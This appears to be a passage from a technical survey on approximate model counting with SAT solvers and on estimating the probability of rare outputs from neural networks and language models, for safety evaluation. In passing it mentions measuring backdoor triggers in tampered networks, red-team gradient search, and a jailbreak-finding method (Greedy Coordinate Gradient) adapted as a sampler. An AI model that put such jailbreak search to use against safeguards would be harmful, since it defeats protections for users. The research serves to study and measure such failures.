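The user gives ApproxMC a formula, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N, where N is the true count, so a tolerance of 0.8 allows the estimate to be off by a factor of at most 1.8.

The program first turns ε into a threshold for the size of a cell, which is the set of solutions that satisfy a given list of parity constraints. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, give the formula as

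threshold = 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)².

The threshold is 72 for ε = 0.8, about 1,300 for ε = 0.1 and about 101,000 for ε = 0.01. It grows roughly as 1/ε² because the relative error of a cell's size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size.

ApproxMC then repeatedly draws a list of random parity constraints and finds the smallest k at which the first k constraints leave fewer solutions than the threshold. The number of solutions in that cell, multiplied by 2^k, is one estimate of N. To count a cell, the program has the solver find a solution, adds a clause that forbids it, and repeats until the count reaches the threshold or no solutions remain.

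In the running example, with m = 40 and N = 1,024, a tolerance of 0.8 gives a threshold of 72. Without constraints, the program finds 72 solutions and stops. One, two and three constraints leave about 512, 256 and 128 solutions, which is still too many, and the fourth leaves about 64. If the solver finds 61 solutions and then answers "no", the estimate is 61 × 16 = 976. The guarantee allows any estimate from 569 to 1,843.

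According to the survey chapter, a single estimate falls outside the promised range with probability at most 0.36. The program outputs the median of its estimates, which can fall outside the range only if at least half of them do. About 70 independent repetitions bring the probability of that below 1%.

Any string that satisfies the first k + 1 constraints on a list also satisfies the first k, so the number of strings left in the cell never increases as k grows. The program can therefore double k until the cell is small enough and then use binary search on the last interval, instead of trying every k. Binary search over the whole list would start in the middle, where the solver often takes much longer because there are more constraints. The solver can also keep clauses it learned in earlier calls, since a clause that follows from the first k constraints still holds when the program adds more.

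The method with fifteen copies of the circuit needed about 1,250 oracle queries for an error of 10%. ApproxMC uses a single copy, which suits SAT solvers better. For the same error, however, it lists up to 1,300 solutions per cell and may make more than 100,000 solver calls over 70 repetitions.

### Solutions instead of yes or no

The 2023 paper *Approximate Model Counting* proves that a counter doesn't need fewer questions when a SAT solver returns whole solutions instead of single bits. For an NP oracle, the argument for how many questions are needed goes back to Stockmeyer. With a fixed tolerance and n variables, a counter must be able to give about n different answers. Since q yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2^q cases, it needs about log n questions. This argument fails when each reply contains n bits.

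The new proof starts from the fact that relabelling the strings doesn't change how many there are. Which solution the oracle returns is therefore uninformative, and a counting algorithm can learn only from whether that solution also belongs to the sets it asked about earlier. The proof then picks one formula from about n^(3/4) candidates whose counts differ by factors of two, and shows that each reply reveals little about which one was picked. The algorithm still needs about log n queries, up to a factor of log log n, even if the oracle returns a uniformly random solution and accepts formulas of exponential size.

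The solutions a SAT solver returns do help with other tasks. The same paper cites UniSamp, an algorithm that draws almost uniform solutions with about log n calls to a SAT solver but would need about n log n calls to an NP oracle. Solutions also help ApproxMC when it lists the contents of a cell. In the running example, ApproxMC with an NP oracle would need either up to 40 more questions per solution or a formula that contains 72 copies of the circuit.

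### What counters could handle between 2019 and 2026

Much of ApproxMC's progress came from improvements to its solver, CryptoMiniSat. *BIRD* (Soos and Meel, 2019) improved how the solver combines parity constraints with ordinary clauses. The resulting version, ApproxMC3, solved 648 more benchmark formulas than ApproxMC2. On formulas that both solved and that took more than a second, ApproxMC3 was on average 284 times as fast.

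According to the survey chapter, the best approximate counters as of 2019 could handle some, but not necessarily all, formulas with half a million variables in under two hours on one machine. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 99% confidence.

Exact counters have improved since then. An exact counter picks a variable and counts the solutions for each of its two values. When the remaining formula splits into parts that share no variables, it counts each part separately and multiplies the results. It also stores each part's count to reuse if that part comes up again. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* by Soos and Meel (2025), a new version of the counter Ganak was given an hour per formula and counted the solutions of 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past Model Counting Competitions, which have been held every year since 2020.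 The best earlier program managed 1,032.

*Model Counting: Theory meets Practice* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), written after a meeting of specialists in February 2026, reports that exact methods now often outperform approximate ones. Approximate counters remain useful for rough estimates on large formulas. They also do well on projected counting, which counts only the distinct settings of some chosen variables. The transformer formula is an extreme case of projected counting, with 2,112 coins among about 2.2 × 10^11 variables.

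Exact counters need formulas that break into independent pieces. A neural network's formula rarely does, even after the counter fixes some of the coins, because every coin affects the output through the same layers.

Decision trees are easier to decompose than neural networks, and a specialised counter can exploit this. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces XCount, a counter designed for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. XCount solved 1,552 of the benchmark problems, while the general-purpose counters Ganak and ApproxMC, which treated the ensembles as ordinary formulas, solved 721 and 579. XCount's counts are approximate, but the error was negligible on most problems that Ganak could also solve.

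### Why long parity constraints slow the solver

A SAT solver guesses values for variables and looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false, since the last one must then be true. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. An OR of many literals is satisfied as soon as one of them is true, but a parity constraint over 1,000 variables doesn't force any value until 999 of them are set, so the solver detects wrong guesses late.

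The main difficulty with parity constraints is reasoning about them through clauses, not the number of clauses they add. With extra variables, a parity over 1,056 coins takes about 4,200 clauses, so two thousand such constraints would add about 9 million clauses to a transformer formula that already has 7 × 10^11. To see why the reasoning is hard, suppose that x1 + x2, x2 + x3 and x1 + x3 must all be odd. Together they add up to 2(x1 + x2 + x3), which is even, but three odd numbers have an odd sum, so no solution exists. A solver that works only with clauses has to discover this by trying cases, and in larger systems the number of cases can grow exponentially.

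Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, solves pure parity systems in polynomial time. CryptoMiniSat therefore stores parity constraints in compact form, separately from the clauses, and applies elimination to them during the search. For years, this separation prevented it from using many of the simplification steps that make modern solvers fast. Soos and Meel's redesign, BIRD, writes the parity constraints as clauses, simplifies the whole formula, recovers the parity constraints from the simplified clauses, and searches with elimination switched on. Before the next simplification, it discards the compact form and repeats the cycle.

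Elimination doesn't make the combined problem easy. For the transformer and p = 10^-9, ApproxMC with a threshold of 72 would need about 2,076 constraints. Elimination then expresses 2,076 of the 2,112 coins as parities of the other 36. As in the previous section, running the model on every remaining string would be no better than random sampling.

A solver does better only if it can reject many strings at once, for example by proving that no input with a certain beginning triggers the rare output. But the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, so about 16 coins nearly determine a token, and choosing the first two of the 33 tokens leaves only about four of the solver's 36 free bits. Reasoning about partial inputs can therefore save almost no work. For p = 10^-100, the solver would have about 338 free bits, enough for about 21 tokens. Reasoning about partial inputs could then save a great deal of work,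 if the solver could do it for a transformer at all.

### Shorter constraints and their cost

Shorter constraints are easier for the solver but separate similar strings less reliably. Suppose each coin enters a constraint with probability 5% instead of 50%, so that a constraint covers about 106 of the transformer's coins. Two strings that differ in w positions then have the same parity with probability

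1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9^w.

This probability is 95% for strings that differ in one position, 67% for ten positions and almost exactly 50% for a hundred. If two strings differ in ten positions, thirty such constraints are about 8,000 times as likely to keep both as thirty full-length ones. If the triggering strings are close together, most cells are empty and a few are overfull. Lower bounds remain valid in this case, but upper bounds can fail, as the previous section explained.

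The damage is limited because a string has few close neighbours. At most 2,112 strings differ from a given coin string in one position, so most pairs in a set of 2^2082 triggering strings must be far apart. Zhao and colleagues, and independently Asteris and Dimakis, used this idea to prove that much shorter constraints suffice when the number of constraints k is proportional to the number of variables. Each variable can then appear in a constraint with a probability on the order of (log k)/k.

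According to the survey chapter, the theorem doesn't apply in most applications because k is far smaller than the number of variables. Rare outputs with long coin strings are an exception. The transformer needs 2,076 constraints on 2,112 coins, so a density of (log k)/k gives about 11 coins per constraint, times whatever constant the theorem requires.

Short constraints give a weaker guarantee, however. With full-length constraints, larger cells give more accurate estimates. The theorem for short constraints only limits the standard deviation of a cell's size to a fixed multiple of its expected size, so larger cells don't improve the guarantee, which is only accurate to within a constant factor. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% requires using several copies of the circuit, which makes the solver's task harder again. The survey chapter also describes a compromise by Meel and Akshay that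 makes later constraints shorter than earlier ones. It keeps ApproxMC's full guarantee and can substantially reduce the running time.

Full-length constraints also have a weakness, which Thornton (2026) analyses in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*. Their average variance depends only on the number of solutions, but on sets of solutions from real circuits a small share of draws is far worse than the average. This happens with the 1,024 triggering strings in the earlier example, which all had the same first 30 bits and took every possible value in the last ten. Four random constraints leave exactly 64 of them in about 98.5% of draws. In the other 1.5%, some combination of the four constraints involves only the first 30 bits. It has the same parity for every triggering string, so the cell contains either none of them or at least 128.

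Thornton's remedy is to collect a few solutions first, then choose random constraints so that no combination of them is constant on this sample. The variance of such constraints never exceeds that of pairwise independent ones, so the counter keeps its guarantee. In the example, five sufficiently varied triggering strings ensure that every draw leaves exactly 64. Thornton also found that a single-draw counter missed the true count less often with these constraints, even when the sampled solutions were clustered. A solver that can list a cell can also find the sample needed for a rare output.

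### Checking the counter

ApproxMC's guarantee depends on both the program and the solver working correctly. A false "no" from the solver would make the estimate too low. Tan and colleagues built a system that checks each run.

A single proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, establishes that the ApproxMC algorithm gives its promised accuracy with the promised probability. For each run, a modified ApproxMC also writes a certificate, which a separate verified program checks. To confirm an estimate at level k, the checker needs the solutions in the final cell, a proof that the cell has no others, and enough solutions at level k − 1 to reach the threshold. It checks solutions by substituting them into the formula, so each estimate requires only one refutation, the proof that the final cell has no other solutions. The number of refutations depends on the required confidence and not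 on the number of variables, although ApproxMC itself may make many thousands of solver calls.

Existing checkers for refutations with parity constraints could not handle formulas as large as ApproxMC's, so the team extended the solver and the checkers to record parity reasoning directly. With the same time and memory limits as the counter, the checker fully confirmed 84.7% of the runs that had produced a certificate. The certified results still depend on a trusted source of random bits.

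The work also uncovered a bug in how CryptoMiniSat manipulated parity constraints, which the solver's usual random testing could not have found. The smaller faults were slightly biased random bits, infinite loops on some random seeds, and minor gaps in the published analysis. According to Tan and colleagues, neither ApproxMC's developers nor its users had known of any of these problems, all of which have since been fixed. For a rare output, a certificate would confirm the count for the formula, but someone would still have to show that the formula describes the network correctly.

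### Machine words and real numbers

Translating every multiplication into gates makes the formulas large. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can also work with variables that stand for machine words or real numbers. Formulas over fixed-width machine words, known as bit-vectors, are the natural way to describe a network with 8-bit arithmetic. The bit-vector counter in *CSB* (2026) counted 640 of 661 benchmark formulas in its approximate mode and 418 in its exact mode, while the previous best approximate counter, SMTApproxMC, counted 111.

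Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, also allowed real-valued and floating-point variables. Their counter, pact, finished on 456 of 3,119 benchmark formulas (about 15%), compared with 83 for the best earlier method. The earlier method used several copies of the formula to sharpen its estimate, as in the textbook proof, whereas pact lists the solutions in a cell, as ApproxMC does.

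The counter counts only settings of the bit-vector variables. For a neural network, these would be the coins, and the signals inside the network could be real or floating-point numbers. The coins determine the signals, so the count is the number of coin strings that trigger the rare output. If the network also receives real-valued noise, the count is less useful, because a coin string counts as a solution if at least one value of the noise triggers the rare output, even if that value is extremely unlikely. A formula with exact real arithmetic would also leave out the network's rounding.

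### Counting the inputs of neural networks

NPAQ, which Baluta and colleagues built in 2019, applies ApproxMC to binarized networks, in which all weights and signals are +1 or −1. A unit in such a network fires when enough of its inputs match its weights, so the formula can count matches and compare the total with a fixed number, without multiplication. NPAQ encodes each comparison as a sorting circuit, adds the property of interest to the formula, and uses ApproxMC to count the satisfying assignments to the input bits.

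The tested networks had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The networks for handwritten digits took 10-by-10 images of black or white pixels, so their inputs had 100 bits. The team generated 1,056 formulas from 84 networks, and NPAQ estimated the number of solutions for 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. The tolerance was 0.8 and the permitted failure probability 0.2, so an estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction, with up to a 20% chance of a larger error.

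The estimates measured how many small changes to an image alter the network's prediction, and how often a prediction about a person changes with an attribute such as gender. For networks that an attacker had tampered with so that a certain pattern in the image produces a chosen answer, they measured how often the pattern worked.

These were useful tests of the method, but they did not always require solver-based counting. About 79 million images differ from a given 10 by 10 image in at most five pixels, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. If a few percent of the changes alter the prediction, a few thousand random ones are enough to estimate that share well within a factor of 1.8. The counter has a clear advantage only when the share is tiny and the set of inputs is too large to list.

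*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) addresses networks with ordinary weights and ReLU units. It gives an exact method that repeatedly splits the input range until each part is provably either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe parts. Because the number of parts can grow exponentially, the paper also introduces CountingProVe, a randomized method with a provable probabilistic bound on the count. Like SampleCount in the previous section, CountingProVe randomly narrows the problem until exact counting becomes feasible, then scales up the result. One of its benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights.

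A follow-up by the same group, ε-ProVe, looks for the regions of the input space where a network is safe. It estimates the network's range of outputs in a region from random samples, which is much faster than proving the range. But its guarantee has the same limit as random sampling. If 3,500 random points in a region are all safe, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.8% of the region is safe. The unsafe fraction could still be as large as 0.2%, which is two million times larger than 10^-9.

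### The distance to a small transformer

The table compares these results with the four-layer transformer in 8-bit arithmetic. The network rows give the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass, which is about the number of weights for the smaller networks.

| What counters have handled | Size | Four-layer transformer | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| General formulas, as of 2019 | 500,000 variables | 2.2 × 10^11 variables | 5.6 |
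| NPAQ's largest formulas | a few million variables | 2.2 × 10^11 variables | almost 5 |
| NPAQ's largest network | about 51,000 one-bit products | 444 million multiply-adds | 3.9 |
| ACAS Xu networks | about 13,000 multiply-adds | 444 million multiply-adds | 4.5 |

With 32-bit arithmetic, the first two gaps grow by another order of magnitude. Using the smaller one-layer model from Parulekar and Liu's experiments would reduce them by only about half an order of magnitude. At ten bytes per clause, the formula for the 8-bit transformer would take up about seven terabytes before the search begins, so even storing it would be difficult.

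The difficulty is probably greater than these gaps suggest. A solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, so a computer 100,000 times as fast would not close a gap of five orders of magnitude. Transformers also require a different kind of multiplication. In NPAQ's networks and in ACAS Xu, each product involves a fixed weight, but a transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. SAT solvers are notoriously slow at reasoning about such products. Factoring a large number, for example, is a SAT problem about a single multiplication.

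Progress since 2019 has been substantial but not on this scale. Other approximate methods, such as those that simplify the dependence between variables or extrapolate from sampled solutions, often scale better. Li and colleagues warn that these methods give either no guarantee or a one-sided bound that can be arbitrarily loose.

Another approach is to replace the language model with one whose outputs are easier to count. At the meeting in February 2026, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA presented work on "digital twins" of language models, which are probabilistic circuits that allow many probabilities to be computed exactly. A twin can be used, for example, to steer a language model toward text that meets a fixed requirement. One could also compute the probability of a rare output under the twin. The answer would be exact for the twin, but a twin that imitates ordinary text well may still be wrong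 by a large factor about an event of probability 10^-9. Using the result as an estimate of p would require showing that the twin and the language model give the rare output similar probabilities.

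## Adversarial search as the oracle

Red teams can find triggering inputs for networks that are far too large for a SAT solver. Many use gradients: one forward and one backward pass estimate how much each possible change to the input would raise the score of the unwanted output. The search makes a promising change and repeats. To replace the oracle in approximate counting, such a search would have to find triggering inputs that also satisfy parity constraints, and there is a strong argument that it can't.

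### Why parity constraints defeat gradient search

Gradient search depends on partial progress. If a change raises the target's score without making it the model's output, the input is closer to triggering the target, and the search can build on that change. Parity constraints give no such signal, because any edit breaks about half of the constraints that an input satisfied. The number of violated constraints therefore doesn't indicate how close the input is to a solution.

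Replacing each bit with a probability, the usual way to make a discrete problem smooth, doesn't help. Suppose a constraint covers 1,056 coins and the search already gives one value of each coin a probability of 95%. If an even sum counts as +1 and an odd sum as −1, the expected value is 0.9^1056 up to sign, or about 10^-48. The gradient for each coin is about as small, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 0.

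Solving the constraints first does not remove the difficulty. For the four-layer transformer and p = 10^-9, about 2,076 constraints leave 36 free coins that determine all the others. Flipping one free coin flips each of the other 2,076 with probability 1/2, so it replaces nearly all 33 tokens. Every neighbouring input is effectively a fresh random draw, so the search becomes random sampling.

One triggering text is enough to satisfy many constraints. If each of its 33 tokens has probability 1/1,000, about 2^1783 coin strings generate the text, and linear algebra can find one that satisfies around 1,700 random constraints. This proves only that p is at least the probability of the text, here 10^-99. To satisfy more constraints, the search needs other texts, and each extra constraint halves the share of them that qualify. A search that the constraints don't guide could just as well add up the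 probabilities of the texts it finds. If p is 10^-9, there are about 10^90 triggering texts of this probability.

Constraints on five coins are less disruptive, since replacing a token violates only about 7% of them, though that is still more than 100 out of 2,000. All of this is inferred from the structure of the constraints, not from experiments.

### Tilting the input distribution

In practice, researchers use search to construct the distribution Q for importance sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator this way if the weights D(x)/Q(x) are computable.

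Their two importance-sampling methods both tilt D toward inputs with a high score s(x):

Q(x) = D(x) × e^(s(x)/T) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T controls the strength of the tilt, and a high T leaves D almost unchanged. Among all distributions, the tilted one gives the best trade-off between a high average score and staying close to D.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each token position its own tilted distribution. A token's score is its estimated effect, averaged over inputs drawn from Q, on the target's logit, which is the number the model assigns to the target token before choosing an output. Because Q depends on the scores, the method alternates between updating Q and updating the scores. It starts with Q = D, draws 256 inputs, updates the scores from their gradients, and repeats this 256 times. Each batch also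 yields an estimate of p, and the final estimate is the average over batches. Because the positions are independent, Q(x) is a product over positions and the importance weights can be computed exactly.

This method works well when each token contributes to the target's logit more or less separately. Wu and Hilton give the counterexample of a model that produces the target only when the last two tokens are equal. If these tokens are drawn uniformly from 1,000 possibilities, p is 1/1,000 and no token is better than any other on average. But if Q happens to give more probability to one token in the last position, the same token's score in the position before it rises, and Q may concentrate on that pair.

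Suppose Q gives this token probability 0.9 in both positions. Then 81% of the draws trigger the output, all with the same weight of about 1.2 × 10^-6. The other 999 matching pairs together come up about once in 100,000 draws, with a weight of about 100. A sample of 1,000 draws therefore gives an estimate near 10^-6 about 99% of the time, which is a thousand times too low. In the remaining 1%, the estimate is about 0.1, a hundred times too high. The expected estimate is exactly 1/1,000, so the estimator is unbiased, but it needs about a hundred times as many draws as random sampling to reach the same standard error. A typical sample would not reveal the problem, because most draws trigger the output and all of those have the same weight.

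### Sampling with a random walk

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) allows tokens to depend on each other and scores the whole input by the target's logit. There is no simple way to sample directly from the resulting Q, so the method uses a random walk over inputs. At each step, it proposes replacing one token, favouring replacements that are likely to raise the logit, judging by the gradient. It then accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input as often as it would be drawn from Q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a published method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

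The weight of a triggering input is Z × e^(−s(x)/T), but Z is unknown. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same samples, using the fact that 1/Z is the average of e^(−s(x)/T) under Q. The estimate of p is then the sum of e^(−s(x)/T) over the triggering samples divided by the same sum over all samples.

The walk must visit ordinary inputs as well as triggering ones, because if every sample triggered the output, the ratio would be 1 whatever p is. The walk can also visit too few triggering inputs if they form separate clusters and it reaches only some of the clusters, or none. According to Wu and Hilton, how they estimate Z matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

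Both methods also need a suitable temperature. Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. Random sampling can estimate probabilities of that size, so tuning the temperature doesn't require knowing the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that do not search for a triggering input. Both run the model on random inputs, fit a distribution to its activations, and extrapolate into the tail.

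The main method is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It starts from the model's activations after the last layer, 512 numbers from which the model computes the logits of all tokens. A linear change of coordinates makes these numbers uncorrelated, with variance 1. QLD then splits each activation vector into a part a, along the direction of the shortest vector that would make the model output the target, and a remainder b.

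The method next treats a and b as independent and pairs every sample's a with every sample's b. This turns 2^16 (65,536) real samples into 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form an interval, so the method can sort the a values and count how many fall inside instead of checking each pair.

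How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed. If the target appears whenever a exceeds a high threshold, QLD needs about 1/p samples, like random sampling. If it appears whenever a + b exceeds a threshold, about 1/√p samples are enough, because each part only has to be moderately large. For p = 10^-9, that is roughly 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If the condition uses a + 2b instead, the number is about 100,000.

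The more serious condition is independence. Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other, particularly in their extremes. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods, which suggests that the independence assumption limits its accuracy.

The second method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and estimates the chance that the gap closes.

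### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The eight input distributions were hexadecimal strings, capitalised words from Python identifiers, Python code ending in a colon, Python code starting with "if", shouted text in capitals, random English words, random Spanish words, and a prompt with a repeated pattern such as "A for American R for Return". They used the first four distributions to develop the methods and the other four for testing, and got similar results on both sets.

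For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens at random among those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured on 2^32 random inputs. Hexadecimal strings had only 159 such tokens in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model. Each method could make about 2^16 model calls, too few for most targets to appear even once in random samples. The methods did not use quite the same amount of compute, because ITGIS and MHIS also needed backward passes and a separate run for each target, whereas QLD used the same 65,536 samples for all of them.

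Wu and Hilton passed every estimate x through a function ax^c + b to keep the Itakura–Saito loss finite for estimates of 0. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution, and when scoring a token, they fitted the function on the other tokens only. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" is the loss from giving every token the same estimate, chosen optimally, which stands in for random sampling.

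| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best, QLD came third, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models and which ITGIS cannot represent.

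None of these estimates is precise. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 4 times too low, or about 11 times too high. The best constant's loss of 2.62 is equivalent to every estimate being about 5 times too low, or about 36 times too high.

The averages also hide large differences between distributions. On the repeated-pattern prompt, MHIS reached a loss of 0.55 with the four-layer model, while ITGIS had 2.30. On Spanish words, ITGIS had 1.66 and MHIS 2.19. On hexadecimal strings, no method got below 2.08, compared with 2.48 for the constant. For ITGIS on these strings, the tuning had chosen the weakest tilt available, T = 5, which suggests that the gradients gave little useful direction.

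### Splitting a rare event into likely steps

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to triggering, such as the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, which reaches 0 when the target wins. With rising levels L1, L2 and so on up to LK = 0, and a random input's score s,

p = Pr[s ≥ L1] × Pr[s ≥ L2 given s ≥ L1] × … × Pr[s ≥ LK given s ≥ L(K−1)].

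The algorithm starts with a population of random inputs. It sets the first level so that a fixed share of them, say 40%, lies above it, and discards those below. It then refills the population with copies of the survivors and moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level. This gives a fresh population from the part of the distribution above the first level. The process repeats with higher levels until the inputs above the level produce the target output. The estimated probability of that output is the product of the surviving shares at each level.

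If 40% of the samples survive each level, reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. With a population of 2,000 and perfect mixing, the relative standard error would be about 13%. The method replaces one infeasible sampling problem with 23 easy ones, much as the product of shares did in the reduction from counting to sampling.

The algorithm's accuracy depends on the score and on the moves. The score has to rank near misses correctly, since the algorithm discards low-scoring inputs early, even if a small change would have made them trigger the event. A yes-or-no property such as "the code contains a bug" provides no such ranking by itself. The moves must spread the copies through the whole region above the current level. Otherwise, the population may consist of descendants of a few early survivors and miss other routes to the event.

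Stefan Webb and others used splitting for image classifiers in 2019. Images are convenient because a small random change to the pixels gives a slightly different image. Text has no equally small changes, so Parulekar and Liu applied the method to the activations after the network's last layer, which vary continuously. They call their version Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

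The algorithm has to compute how likely each activation vector is. Parulekar and Liu run the model on 65,536 random inputs, apply the same kind of coordinate change as QLD, and model each of the 512 coordinates as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. At each level, the algorithm then moves a population of 2,000 vectors in 900 small steps, guided by the gradient of this fitted distribution.

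Even a perfect run estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, not under D. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings with the two-layer model. With very heavy tails, none of the estimates was 1,000 or more times too low, compared with one at the default setting and 11 with a normal distribution. Dropping the assumption that the 512 numbers are independent fixed the one failure at the default setting. The moves seemed to mix well, so the fitted tail was the more likely cause of the errors. Some of the vectors the algorithm visits may not correspond to any text.

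### How the loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with the same three models and eight distributions, but without the fitted function. They argue that choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. In their replacement loss, a parameter α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss is nearly the same as Itakura–Saito, so it penalizes underestimates more.

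| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

ITGIS and MHIS, the winners in the first comparison, came last. They often found no triggering input and returned exactly 0, which the fitted function in the first comparison had turned into a sensible small number. At α = 2, a single 0 incurs a penalty of about 3,000 for a token with probability 10^-9 and about 30 million for a token with probability 10^-5, so the large averages mostly reflect how often a method returned 0. The size of this penalty depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose, but the best method at each α stayed the same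 over a wide range of choices.

GA-AMLS did best when overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, except for a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu had corrected a bug in QLD's published code, which improved its results.

When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the noisiest reference probabilities, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage is clearest for tokens with probabilities below about 5 × 10^-7, where it had the lower loss in all three models. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target and three to seven times as long as the importance-sampling methods.

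Repeating a run is a poor check on the accuracy of its estimate. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for a target usually agreed closely, but the errors varied from target to target by factors of 4 to 1,000. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance.

### Rare events in a model's own output

Other work from 2026 fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random sampling produces a rare output. The weights are easier to compute in this setting, because a language model assigns an exact probability to every text it writes. If Q is also a language model, the weight of a text is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability for each token divided by Q's.

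Yang and colleagues build Q by adjusting the original model's weights. Their training raises a smooth stand-in for the event, such as the average log-probability of a forbidden token, and penalises Q for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, Q collapses onto a few ways of producing the event, as in the example with two equal tokens. They express the danger as a formula. If Q produces the event with probability r, the relative variance of an estimate from n samples is

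(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far Q's distribution over triggering texts differs from the original model's. In the two-token example, r is 0.81, which looks excellent, but χ² is about 80,000.

In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, the event is that a given token appears anywhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next, and the sum of these probabilities until the token first appears is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, so they had accurate reference values down to 10^-9.

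In 50-token outputs of GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probabilities of events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Random sampling needed about 92 million. Counting the 38,400 outputs used in training, the method still reduced computation by a factor of about 950. On Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the savings in samples were large but generally smaller than on GPT-2 Small.

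The savings shrank when the event became more complicated. For ten-token outputs that had to contain "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, which had a probability of 3.7 × 10^-6, the method used 196 times fewer samples than random sampling but only 11 times less computation. For similar events with probabilities above about 10^-4, random sampling took less computation. A real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, would be harder still, because it requires finding a smooth stand-in that covers every way the failure can happen. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command. Their penalty cannot recover routes to the event that the stand-in does not cover.

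Dorman and colleagues use a random walk over whole outputs. Each step cuts the current text at some point and lets the model write a new ending, which the walk accepts or rejects. They run walks at several strengths of tilt and combine all the samples, solving for the unknown normalising constants together. They test this on a small model that writes children's stories, looking at unusually hard-to-read stories and stories with extreme probabilities. Yang and colleagues tried this sampler on their token events with somewhat more computation than their own method used, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 10^-5. They were testing a competing method on events they chose themselves, but the result is consistent with the general difficulty of moving between isolated groups of texts.

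Yang and colleagues also describe a method by Rico Angell and others that steers a model's activations toward harmful outputs. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for probabilities around 10^-4. Building the steering requires examples of the harmful output, which are hard to obtain when the output is much rarer than this.

### What the estimates guarantee

ITGIS and the method of Yang and colleagues are unbiased, provided that Q gives every triggering input or output a positive probability. A nonnegative estimate with mean p exceeds 2p with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent runs all exceed 2p with probability at most 1/1,024. Half the smallest of the ten estimates is therefore a lower bound on p with more than 99.9% confidence, however poor the search was. If any run finds no triggering input, the bound is 0.

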